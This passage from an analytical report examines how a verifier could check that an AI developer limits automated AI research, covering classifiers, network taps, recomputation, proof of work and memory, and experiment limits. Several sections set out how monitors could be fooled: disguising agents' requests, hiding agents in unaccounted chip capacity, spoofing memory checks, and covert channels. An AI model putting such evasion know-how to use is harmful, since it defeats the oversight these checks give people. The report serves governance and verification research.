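| 2% | 4% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 5% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 6% | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 6% | 23.8% | 20.9% |

If the verifier assumes a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent when the true rate is 6, the estimated share of research requests rises from 2 per cent to 3.1, which could make a compliant developer appear to be cheating. Reading more requests wouldn't help, since the same mistake would affect all of them. To keep this error below 0.2 percentage points, the verifier would need to know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.18 points. At 95 per cent confidence, that would take roughly 56,000 requests already known not to be research. The rate would also change whenever customers changed what they asked for, for instance after a popular course on training small models.

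In the table's last row, where research makes up 20 per cent of requests, the same mistake changes the estimate by less than a point, and about four-fifths of the flagged requests are research. A classifier might therefore detect a developer moving a large part of its serving capacity to research agents, even if it would be of little use for measuring a share of 2 per cent. The verifier should also weight requests by length. If research requests were five times as long as the others and made up 2 per cent of requests, they would account for about 9 per cent of the tokens.

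Combining requests from the same session would also reduce false alarms, but the errors would cluster, because a hospital's engineer who asks one question about training a model will probably ask ten. If errors were independent, a session of ten ordinary requests would get five or more flags only about six times in 100,000. Clustering would make this more frequent.

A developer could lower the estimate by disguising its agents' requests. If it rewrote them so that the classifier caught only half, the estimate would be 1 per cent for a true share of 2 per cent. If the classifier flagged them no more often than customers' requests, the estimate would be zero.

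Even a classifier that identified AI research perfectly from the content of requests would count outside customers' research along with the developer's. If the developer's research made up 2 per cent of requests and customers' research another 1 per cent, the corrected estimate would be 3 per cent. That would be right for AI research as a whole, but one and a half times the developer's share. To subtract the customers' part, the verifier would need the account records, and it would be reading the requests because it couldn't rely on those records.

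## Re-running samples of the work and accounting for all capacity

A verifier that reads requests or checks labels depends on the developer to provide honest records. A more ambitious scheme would test whether the records are true and cover everything the chips did. The developer would record all its inference, and a computer that both sides trust would re-run a random sample chosen by the verifier, a step known as recomputation. The verifier would then add up the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

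### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into four parts. The verifier has to confirm that the prover described its computing accurately, that this computing obeys the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A prover that wants to cheat will target the weakest part, so the scheme is only about as strong as that part.

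They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all four parts on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of what it ran | Current features are probably hackable, and replacing chips is expensive |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips or servers | Tapping every link would require redesigned hardware |
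| Sensors outside the chip | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted computers re-run samples | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few staff may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States spy on each other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

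The framework covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Anthropic's 30,000 agents may have needed between 500 and 20,000 chips, so a similar operation could be too small for the framework to cover. Baker and colleagues warn that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. Layers that rely on staff to report violations might also miss them, because a few people could run thousands of research agents. By comparison, Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, any of whom might have reported a violation.

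### From a network tap to a verdict

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a full design that combines taps with recomputation. Cankaya assumes that the prover and verifier are rival states with excellent hackers, and that the equipment has to be fitted to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Some of the parts exist as products or prototypes, but the complete system is still a proposal.

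One example is the research agent whose training script keeps running out of memory. Its request enters a pod of a few hundred chips through the pod's link to the outside, and the answer leaves the same way. A tap on that link copies all the traffic, including file transfers and other users' requests, without interpreting it. The tap hashes each group of packets and sends out only the hashes, which both sides store. The hashes would expose any later change to the text without revealing the text itself.

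The prover keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest listing what each stretch of traffic contained. For example, the prover might write that certain hashes cover a request to the approved coding model and the model's answer.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching traffic into an auditing room inside its data centre. The room is cut off from the outside except for a few controlled links. Computers there rebuild the request, check it against the hash and the manifest, rerun the declared model on it and compare the result with the recorded answer.

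If the prover can't produce traffic that matches the hash, it fails the audit. If the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the model, or something may have malfunctioned. Cankaya wants both sides to settle in advance how to investigate, because a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

The sample can be small. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

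1 − (1 − p)^n.

After 300 checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the records are false. After 3,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.1 per cent. These numbers don't depend on the size of the fleet, so a developer that answers billions of requests needs no more checks than one that answers millions.

But the verifier can only sample work that left a record. A hidden agent could work inside the pod for hours, with its harness running on one of the pod's ordinary processors, and send out nothing until it had a result. To catch this, the verifier also has to account for the chips' time.

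### Protecting secrets during an audit

The auditing room handles model weights and customers' text, which a rival state would want. Neither side can trust a computer that the other supplies. Cankaya thinks making a chip that both sides trust is close to impossible, partly because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly undetectable even under an electron microscope.

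The room would therefore hold at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and no output leaves the room until their results agree. If there is no problem, the output can be just the hashes the verifier asked about. The links use optical splitters, in which fused glass fibres divide the light between two cables. Both sides can inspect a splitter because it contains no electronics.

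Re-running a large model also takes fast AI chips, which someone might have tampered with. Cankaya would give those chips only the input, while a small, secure device holds the recorded answer and compares it with the chips' output. A compromised chip then can't fake a match, because it has no access to the recorded answer.

The verifier's cluster could still leak one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two sides would need to limit how many disagreements they tolerate.

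Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing room. They can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that ten A100s could produce about 1,100 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.28 per cent. Proofs for research agents would take far more computation, because frontier models are much larger and a coding agent's request can be nearly 40 times as long.

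### Why a re-run may not match

Recomputation is complicated by the fact that a model often gives different answers to the same request. This happens partly because the software usually picks each token with some randomness. The prover can account for this randomness by recording the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

Rounding is a harder problem. Chips store each value with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

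A language model adds up thousands of products for each value it calculates, and because of rounding, the order of addition can slightly change the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the chips divide up the model and how many requests share the batch. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer may then be different too.

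Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating a computation exactly and a remedy for each. For instance, whole-number arithmetic avoids most of the rounding problem. Another obstacle is that some models send a token to a different expert if the preferred one is busy with other requests. The remedy is to re-run the entire batch, which would bring other customers' requests into the audit.

Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible without slowing the prover down. The prover must record the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the chips divide the model, the software versions and the batch size, which is the only one of these that changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, using software that imitates the order in which the chip adds numbers. That software is not yet optimised for speed, and the delay it would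 cause with a frontier model is unknown.

The only error rate available for prototypes is second-hand. Clymer's essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* says that in current prototypes, an undeclared model could produce 1 per cent of a server's output without raising suspicion. The essay doesn't name the prototypes, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Reducing that error would make it harder to run research agents on an unapproved model, but it wouldn't affect agents that use an approved one, because their answers would pass even a perfect re-run.

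### What a successful re-run proves

A match shows which model ran and on what input. Together with the tap's records, it shows which chips did the work and when. This is far more than a verifier could learn from power readings or byte counts. The check would expose a developer that ran its agents on an unreleased model while claiming to serve an approved one.

Re-running a sample of requests would not show whom the model was working for, since a research agent's request and a bank's would both pass. The manifest might name an account for each request, but the developer writes the manifest, and the network tap can't confirm the names because it only records packets arriving from the developer's gateway.

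Cankaya says the design could also verify that a developer uses only approved models and scaffolds (another word for harnesses), and only for permitted purposes. Checking a model against a list is mechanical. A harness is harder to check, although the request shows parts of it, such as its instructions and the tools it offers the model. If an agreement banned harnesses that can launch training runs, a sampled request that listed a tool for launching them would be evidence of a violation. But the harness normally runs outside the pod, so the re-run confirms only the text the harness sent. A developer could give its research agents the same approved coding harness that the bank uses, and the agents could launch training runs with ordinary typed commands.

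Checking the purpose of a request requires judging its content. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch, and proposes that AI "inspector agents" read the sampled records. If 2 per cent of requests were for research, a random sample of 149 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The inspector would still have to recognise it as research, and would be prone to the same errors as content classifiers.

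Inspectors can reread stored records later, which is an advantage over a live filter. A developer that disguises its agents' requests today must also anticipate what better software might detect in two years. If the developer later released a model trained by a new method, inspectors could also search the old records for the sessions in which the agents developed it.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would cost about 0.01 per cent as much as the inference, or less. The obstacle is privacy, since some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't keep any of their data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing data for a short period, perhaps days, which would rule out most later searches. They also consider letting small customers simply assert that they comply. A developer could exploit this by spreading its agents over many small accounts, so the verifier would have to check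 the identities of a sample of those customers.

### Accounting for the chips' time

In this field, "proof of work" means evidence that the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing the chips did. The verifier re-runs a sample, measures how much chip time it takes, scales the result up to all the declared work and compares the total with the fleet's capacity. If 1,000 chips were available for an hour and the declared work needed 950 chip-hours, 5 per cent of the capacity is unaccounted for. Those 50 chip-hours may have gone to hidden work, or the chips may have been idle or running inefficiently.

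It is difficult to judge from outside how efficiently a prover uses its chips. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips can run at from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their peak speed, depending on the work and the software. Suppose the verifier believes that 40 per cent is the best anyone can achieve, and that the declared work would take all 1,000 chip-hours at that rate. If the prover has secretly reached 50 per cent, it needs only 800 chip-hours and can use the other 200 for hidden work without creating a discrepancy in its accounts. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent to be safe, an honest prover that reaches only 40 per cent will seem to have a fifth of its capacity unaccounted for.

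Automated research could make this worse, because research agents find ways to run AI software faster. IFP notes that Anthropic's models are already much better than humans at speeding up model training when given the same amount of time. A developer might well keep such a discovery secret for commercial reasons, even if it did not intend to cheat.

A prover could also claim more work than it did, which coding agents make easy. In the earlier example of a 79,000-token request, only 2,000 tokens were new. The prover could reuse the cache for the rest but claim to have processed the whole request from scratch, taking credit for nearly 40 times as many tokens as it actually processed. The re-run wouldn't expose this, because the answer is the same either way. To address this, Baker and colleagues would require provers to make reasonable use of caching, so that the verifier could credit only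 the new tokens.

"Proof of memory" applies the same idea to storage. The verifier fills the memory that the declared work doesn't need with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A chip can answer quickly only if it holds the data, so that memory can't also hold a hidden model.

Clymer's example is a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes (GB) of memory each. A hidden model of 1 GB would take up only 0.005 per cent of that memory, so the check has to account for almost all of it. Hidden research agents that use the approved model are easier to exclude, because each needs space for its own KV cache. For the 32-billion-weight model described earlier, a session of 79,000 tokens needs about 21 GB. If 5 per cent of the rack's memory were unaccounted for, it could hold about 45 hidden sessions, but 0.1 per cent would be too little for even one.

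That would make proof of memory unusually useful against hidden agents, but it is hard to carry out while a server is working, because honest sessions start, grow and end all the time. The prover might also answer the verifier's questions from another server's memory, which adds a delay of only a microsecond or two. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can detect a delay that small.

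### Why 95 per cent is not enough for research agents

Clymer's 95 per cent threshold for proof of work or memory comes from a scenario about reinforcement learning. In it, a cheating developer generates rollouts on its monitored chips and calculates the weight updates at a secret site, which might hold 5 per cent of its chips. If the verifier can also keep hidden work on the monitored chips below 5 per cent, those chips add little to what the secret site could do alone.

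Clymer later added a more hopeful note to the essay. He now thinks it is feasible to develop such measures at short notice, expects prototypes of some of them within months, and says proof of memory and recomputation would probably work. This forecast has not yet been tested, but it makes the 95 per cent threshold look easier to reach.

Even if a verifier reached it, the remaining 5 per cent could hold a great many research agents. The number of hidden agents is

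N = u × C × r / a,

where u is the unaccounted share of capacity, C is the number of chips, r is the number of tokens each chip produces per second, and a is the number each agent writes per second.

Assume 1.7 million chips, which is close to Epoch's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents. If 1 per cent of their capacity is unaccounted for, each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and each agent writes 100, then

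N = 0.01 × 1,700,000 × 1,000 / 100 = 170,000.

If each chip produces only 100 tokens a second, the answer is 17,000.

| Unaccounted share | Chips | Hidden agents at 1,000 tokens a second per chip | Hidden agents at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85,000 | 850,000 | 85,000 |
| 1% | 17,000 | 170,000 | 17,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,700 | 17,000 | 1,700 |

If a developer with this fleet only just met Clymer's threshold, it could hide roughly 3 to 28 times as many agents as the 30,000 on Anthropic's main platform. To keep the number of hidden agents below 30,000, the verifier would have to account for all but 1.8 per cent of capacity at the lower speed and all but 0.18 per cent at the higher speed.

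The speed per chip is the most uncertain number here. Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6 convert to about 2,300 tokens a second per H100-equivalent with 8,000-token prompts, 710 with 25,000-token prompts and 60 with 128,000-token prompts. Clymer's figures for Google also give about 60 tokens a second per chip, but that is an average over the company's whole fleet, including chips that were doing other work.

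The number of agents that would fit also depends on how fast each one writes. Agents that spend three-quarters of their time waiting for experiments write only 25 tokens a second on average, so four times as many would fit. But if the developer also had to hide those experiments, they would use some of the same unaccounted chips, leaving fewer for the agents. N is therefore an upper limit on what could be hidden, and a large N is not evidence that anyone is hiding anything.

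A fixed percentage of unaccounted capacity also allows more hidden agents as fleets improve. If one developer's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, as Epoch found for the world's chips, the unaccounted share would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent over that year to keep the number of hidden agents the same.

Clymer's alternative threshold, which is to cut hidden channels below 0.01 per cent of capacity, does even less to stop research agents. On a link limited to 100 kilobytes a second, it leaves 10 bytes a second for hidden messages. That is very little for sending out rollouts, but an agent that had worked inside the rack all day could send a 1,000-token report in just over three minutes.

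### Checking a shift from research to customers

IFP proposes shifting resources away from the riskiest research once it crosses an agreed threshold. Verifying that shift would test all of these methods. Research could continue, and IFP says AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The verifier would therefore have to measure how much compute each kind of work receives, which is harder than checking for a banned activity.

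Checking whether a developer's model has crossed the threshold may be the easier part. The trusted computers that re-run samples could also test the declared model's ability to do AI research, provided the two sides had agreed on a test.

The verifier would next need a baseline. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between the main stages of training, research that isn't training (such as designing experiments) and commercial inference. It doesn't want the law to require this, so a verifier might have no baseline for a company that declined to publish. The categories are also too broad, because research that isn't training includes both the risky work IFP wants to limit and the safety work it wants to expand.

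Suppose a developer with 1.7 million chips uses 50,000 of them for agents doing the riskiest research. It promises to move 30,000 to customers and 10,000 to safety research. Recomputation might show that all 50,000 ran the same approved model before and after the promised change, and proof of work might show that they were busy throughout, but neither would show whether the developer had kept its promise.

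To check the 30,000 chips promised to customers, the verifier would have to show that real customers received more output, which again means checking accounts and payments. For the 10,000 promised to safety research, it would have to judge what the agents were working on. An agent investigating why a model ignores its instructions might be fixing a danger or improving a product, and honest experts could disagree about which.

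Judging the records correctly would be harder than sampling them. The 50,000 chips are 2.9 per cent of the fleet, and after the move 0.6 per cent of the fleet would remain on risky research. If the verifier drew 3,000 records in proportion to the chip time they used, and inspectors judged each one correctly, it could measure the original share to within about 0.6 percentage points and would easily see the fall. But inspectors' mistakes could shift the estimate by more than the fall.

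The developer could also move the agents out of the declared work. The 40,000 chips it promised to reassign are only 2.4 per cent of the fleet, so a verifier that could account for just 95 per cent of capacity couldn't tell whether the risky research had stopped or moved to the other 5 per cent.

The promise would also need a suitable unit for measuring research. If it limited research to a share of compute, a developer could comply by buying more chips for customers, without stopping any agents. If it limited the number of chips, the developer could run more agents on them each year as the chips and software improved. A limit on tokens would avoid both problems, but a better model might get more research done with the same number of tokens.

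IFP proposes a competition that could show how well these methods work. Teams would run real AI workloads on small clusters and make mock agreements with each other, with prizes for breaking an agreement undetected and for proving that another team had broken one. If an agreement limited automated research, a team could disguise its research agents as customers of the same model. The results would let verifiers estimate their error rates against people who are trying to cheat.

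## Whether experiments and training runs give automated research away

Even if a verifier can't distinguish research agents from other inference, it might be able to ignore them and monitor or limit the experiments needed to test their ideas. Testing an idea usually means training a model, scoring it and comparing it with another model, which takes far more chip time than thinking of the idea. Experiments already use most of developers' research compute.

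Whether that would work depends partly on what the experiments look like to a monitor, but more on how large they have to be.

### The inference inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has become central to training models to reason and use tools, and much of it is inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

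Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing faulty programs. The current version of the model makes G attempts, called rollouts, at each of B tasks, for a total of B × G. Generating these rollouts is inference, and it often runs on the same software that serves customers. If the model uses tools, each rollout alternates between the model's commands and the tools' results, as a research agent's session does.

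A checking program then scores each rollout, for example with 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. In GRPO, a common method, the software compares each score with the scores of the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of four attempts pass, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failures get −1. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even though the chips generated all four attempts.

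Next, the chips update the model's weights, which is the only step in the cycle that is training in the strict sense. The update makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The developer then copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the cycle starts again.

Generating the rollouts usually takes most of the training time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a share of 91 per cent for a model learning maths and 84 per cent for one learning to code, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens. When the limit was 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95 per cent. *SRT* (2026) gives an average of 65 per cent across four training methods for a small model with 1.5 billion weights, and *SortedRL* (2026) says rollouts can consume 70 per cent of computing resources. Gholipour and colleagues measured lower shares in their own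 runs, 49 per cent with ordinary answers and 58 per cent with longer reasoning.

The share of training time that goes to generating rollouts can also change a lot within one project. According to *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a paper on two models that reason in Cantonese, generating rollouts took only 23 per cent of the larger model's short first stage, while weight updates took 41 per cent. In the main stage, as the model's reasoning grew longer, generation took 87 per cent of a typical step. Reinforcement learning in that stage used 1,697 chip-hours, about five times as many as the project's other kinds of training combined.

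All but one of these figures are explicitly shares of time, and the split changes if a verifier counts operations instead. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the developer trains once on everything the model writes, generation accounts for only 25 per cent of the operations. The software may also run each answer through a reference model for comparison, as *CTRL* (2026) describes. This step counts as inference because it changes no weights. If the reference model is the same size, the step takes as many operations as generating the answer, which raises inference's share to 40 per cent.

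Generation takes more time than its share of the arithmetic suggests because memory speed limits decode, and because chips that finish early wait for the longest answers. *History Rhymes* describes one step in which the first chip to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the rollout phase.

A chip can spend weeks on a training run doing almost nothing but inference to generate rollouts. An agreement to restrict training would have to specify whether generating rollouts counts as training, because a monitor that classified chips by what they were doing at each moment could record most of the run as inference.

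Rollouts differ from customer serving in some ways. The developer has the whole batch of tasks from the start instead of waiting for customers to send requests. In the simplest version of the cycle, the chips start each round busy and gradually go idle as the shorter attempts finish. The model also changes after every update, which happened about every eight minutes for the smaller Cantonese model, and Shavit's snapshots would show a new fingerprint each time.

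Some of these differences disappear when developers try to save money by keeping their chips busy. Many systems generate the next rollouts while the previous update is still running, and *CTRL* describes doing both at once on the same chips. One system in Gholipour and colleagues' survey uses idle chips from customer serving.

Even a verifier that recognised reinforcement learning perfectly would learn only that the developer was training a model, not whether agents were doing its research. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train its o1 model in 2024, well before agents did much of the company's research.

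### How small a useful experiment can be

In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, Clymer suggests that AI research might stay fast even if frontier training were slow. Developers could train thousands of small models in parallel. For example, each rack of about 100 chips could train a model the size of GPT-3 every few hours. The racks would exchange experimental results instead of gradients, so an interconnect limit would have little effect. Clymer adds that nobody knows whether training many small models is a good way to improve AI.

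Clymer's "every few hours" is realistic only if training has become much more efficient since 2020. By Shavit's figures, the original GPT-3 run would take 100 H100s just over five weeks. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. If the time needed to match GPT-3 has fallen by a similar factor, a rack running at 40 per cent of its rated speed could do it in about three hours. Clymer's example is therefore plausible for a model that performs as well as GPT-3, but not for a repeat of the original run.

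If each of these runs takes three hours, 1 per cent of a fleet of 1.7 million chips could complete about 1,360 of them a day. Experiments this small could be as hard to notice as the agents that plan them.

The value of small experiments depends on whether an idea that improves a small model also improves a frontier model. The best evidence that it often doesn't comes from a study by Gundlach and colleagues, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates would compound to factors of about 8 and 98. Many of the ideas that helped frontier models must have helped small ones much less, and researchers who tested them only on small models would have underrated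 them.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two simple models. Let Q be a model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is

Q = A × T,

so a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. In the extreme alternative,

Q = min(A, T) × T,

an algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to make use of it. Suppose a researcher improves A from 10 to 20 and tests it with T = 10. Under the first equation, Q doubles from 100 to 200. Under the second, it stays at 100 and the improvement looks worthless, although at T = 20 it would have raised Q from 200 to 400.

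The past difference between small and frontier scale may also reflect what researchers were looking for. Developers kept building larger models, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if compute stopped growing, people or agents might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. The past difference therefore doesn't prove that limiting large experiments would stop progress.

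Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, argues from history in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that small experiments can be enough for algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer experiments close to that size. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it didn't.

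Experiments can therefore be small relative to the frontier, but their absolute size matters more to a verifier, and that can still be large. One of Forethought's examples of a near-frontier experiment uses 1 per cent of a lab's compute. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

Researchers could run much smaller experiments if they could extrapolate reliably from them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run. If the results carry over to frontier scale, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Based on Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, an experiment of that size would occupy one rack of about 100 chips for four to six months. Finishing it within a week would take roughly 2,000 chips, which a verifier would be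 much more likely to notice.

Some improvements hardly need training runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making inference faster or getting better answers out of an existing model. New model architectures take more compute to test. But the easily tested improvements may also run out sooner. For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed.

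METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found a similar limit when it asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results are weak evidence because they came from a single run, but they suggest that agents can run out of good ideas even when testing is cheap.

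### The dispute over compute as a bottleneck

Economists treat the wider question as one of how easily research labour can replace experiments. They often use the formula

Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is the speed of progress in AI software, C is experiment compute, L is research labour by people or agents, and a is the weight given to compute. The substitutability of the two inputs is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from getting any faster. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = C^a × L^(1−a).

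Let a = 0.5, start with C = L = 1, and multiply labour by ten while keeping compute fixed. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8.

At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3.

The lower result is the same as for a job that takes equal time to plan and to test, where the two stages must happen one after the other. If planning becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 55 per cent as long as before, and even instant planning could only halve the time.

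| Substitutability σ | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

Forethought was responding to Epoch AI, which had cited an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same value held for AI research, unlimited labour could speed up progress only about sixfold. Forethought considers manufacturing a poor guide because the estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital roughly doubled, while automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was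 that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

Forethought's other main objection is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can test twice as many models of that ability. The number of experiments would then grow along with labour, even without new chips. The objection holds only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful as frontier models improve, so it depends on the same question of scale.

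Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would do little to slow the early stages of automated research but could limit the later ones. The guess relies heavily on Forethought's view that a ceiling below about 30 times today's speed is implausible. That view is a judgement based on thinking through what abundant labour could do and talking to researchers.

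Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a very large acceleration, in which better software alone would advance AI as much in under a year as multiplying training compute by at least 100,000. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, consider a smaller acceleration. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

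Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how these companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. In their basic model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when salaries rise 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. They estimated it at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute easy to substitute for each other.

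They then replaced total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, to account for experiments needing more compute as models grow. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding frontier experiments would contribute nothing.

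Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This effectively holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would make research compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it.

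The basic estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated, and it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. The lower figure corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is within Forethought's range and would allow unlimited labour to speed up progress more than 300-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They ask instead whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For progress to keep accelerating, they calculate, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

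To estimate how close this threshold is, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came during the 16 points of progress since February 2025, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overstate such gains. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing, so the threshold could still be reached.

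There is very little public data on how much compute agents themselves use. No developer publishes the share of its research spending that goes to inference. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share was at most 1 per cent at the start. Cunningham and colleagues still assume that inference is a small part of research spending.

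Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the best way to settle the dispute is to run experiments on research. Developers could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest either running a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would also help verifiers, because they would show how much a limit on experiments could slow research.

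### What a limit on experiments would do

Suppose an agreement cut a developer's experiment compute to a tenth, while its agents multiplied research labour by ten. With a = 0.5, the speed of progress would change as follows:

| Substitutability σ | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 times |
| 0.83 | 0.6 times |
| 1 | unchanged |
| 2 | 3 times |

If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, automated research can't get much faster without more compute for testing. If the useful tests also have to be large, they are among the easiest activities for a verifier to detect, because training produces a recognisable pattern of power use and the chips in a large run exchange huge gradients. But at σ = 2, where labour substitutes well for experiments, a developer that fully complied with the limit could still do research three times as fast.

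Even if σ is low and research depends on experiments, those experiments could be thousands of runs that each fit in one rack. A verifier couldn't count on noticing individual runs that small, so it would need to account for total chip time very closely. Monitoring works best if σ is low and the experiments are also large enough to notice.

Even large, visible experiments wouldn't show whether agents had planned them. If the researcher in the easy-to-hard example wrote the training script by hand, the chips would still train the same two models on the same data for the same length of time, with the same power draw and traffic between chips.

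The total amount of experimenting is not a good clue either. A developer that already keeps its research chips busy can't run more experiments just because it has more agents. It can choose better experiments and stop failing runs sooner, which might produce more short runs, but a careful human team would do the same. If the total rises, the developer may have bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year.

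More experiments could also mean fewer chips for customers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and ten of them raised this trade-off as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do the work of researchers paid $1 million. At that rate, a developer might move chips from customers to research, and a verifier with reliable records of customer use could see the drop. But the drop wouldn't show that the research was automated, because a developer might also move chips to a large project led by people.

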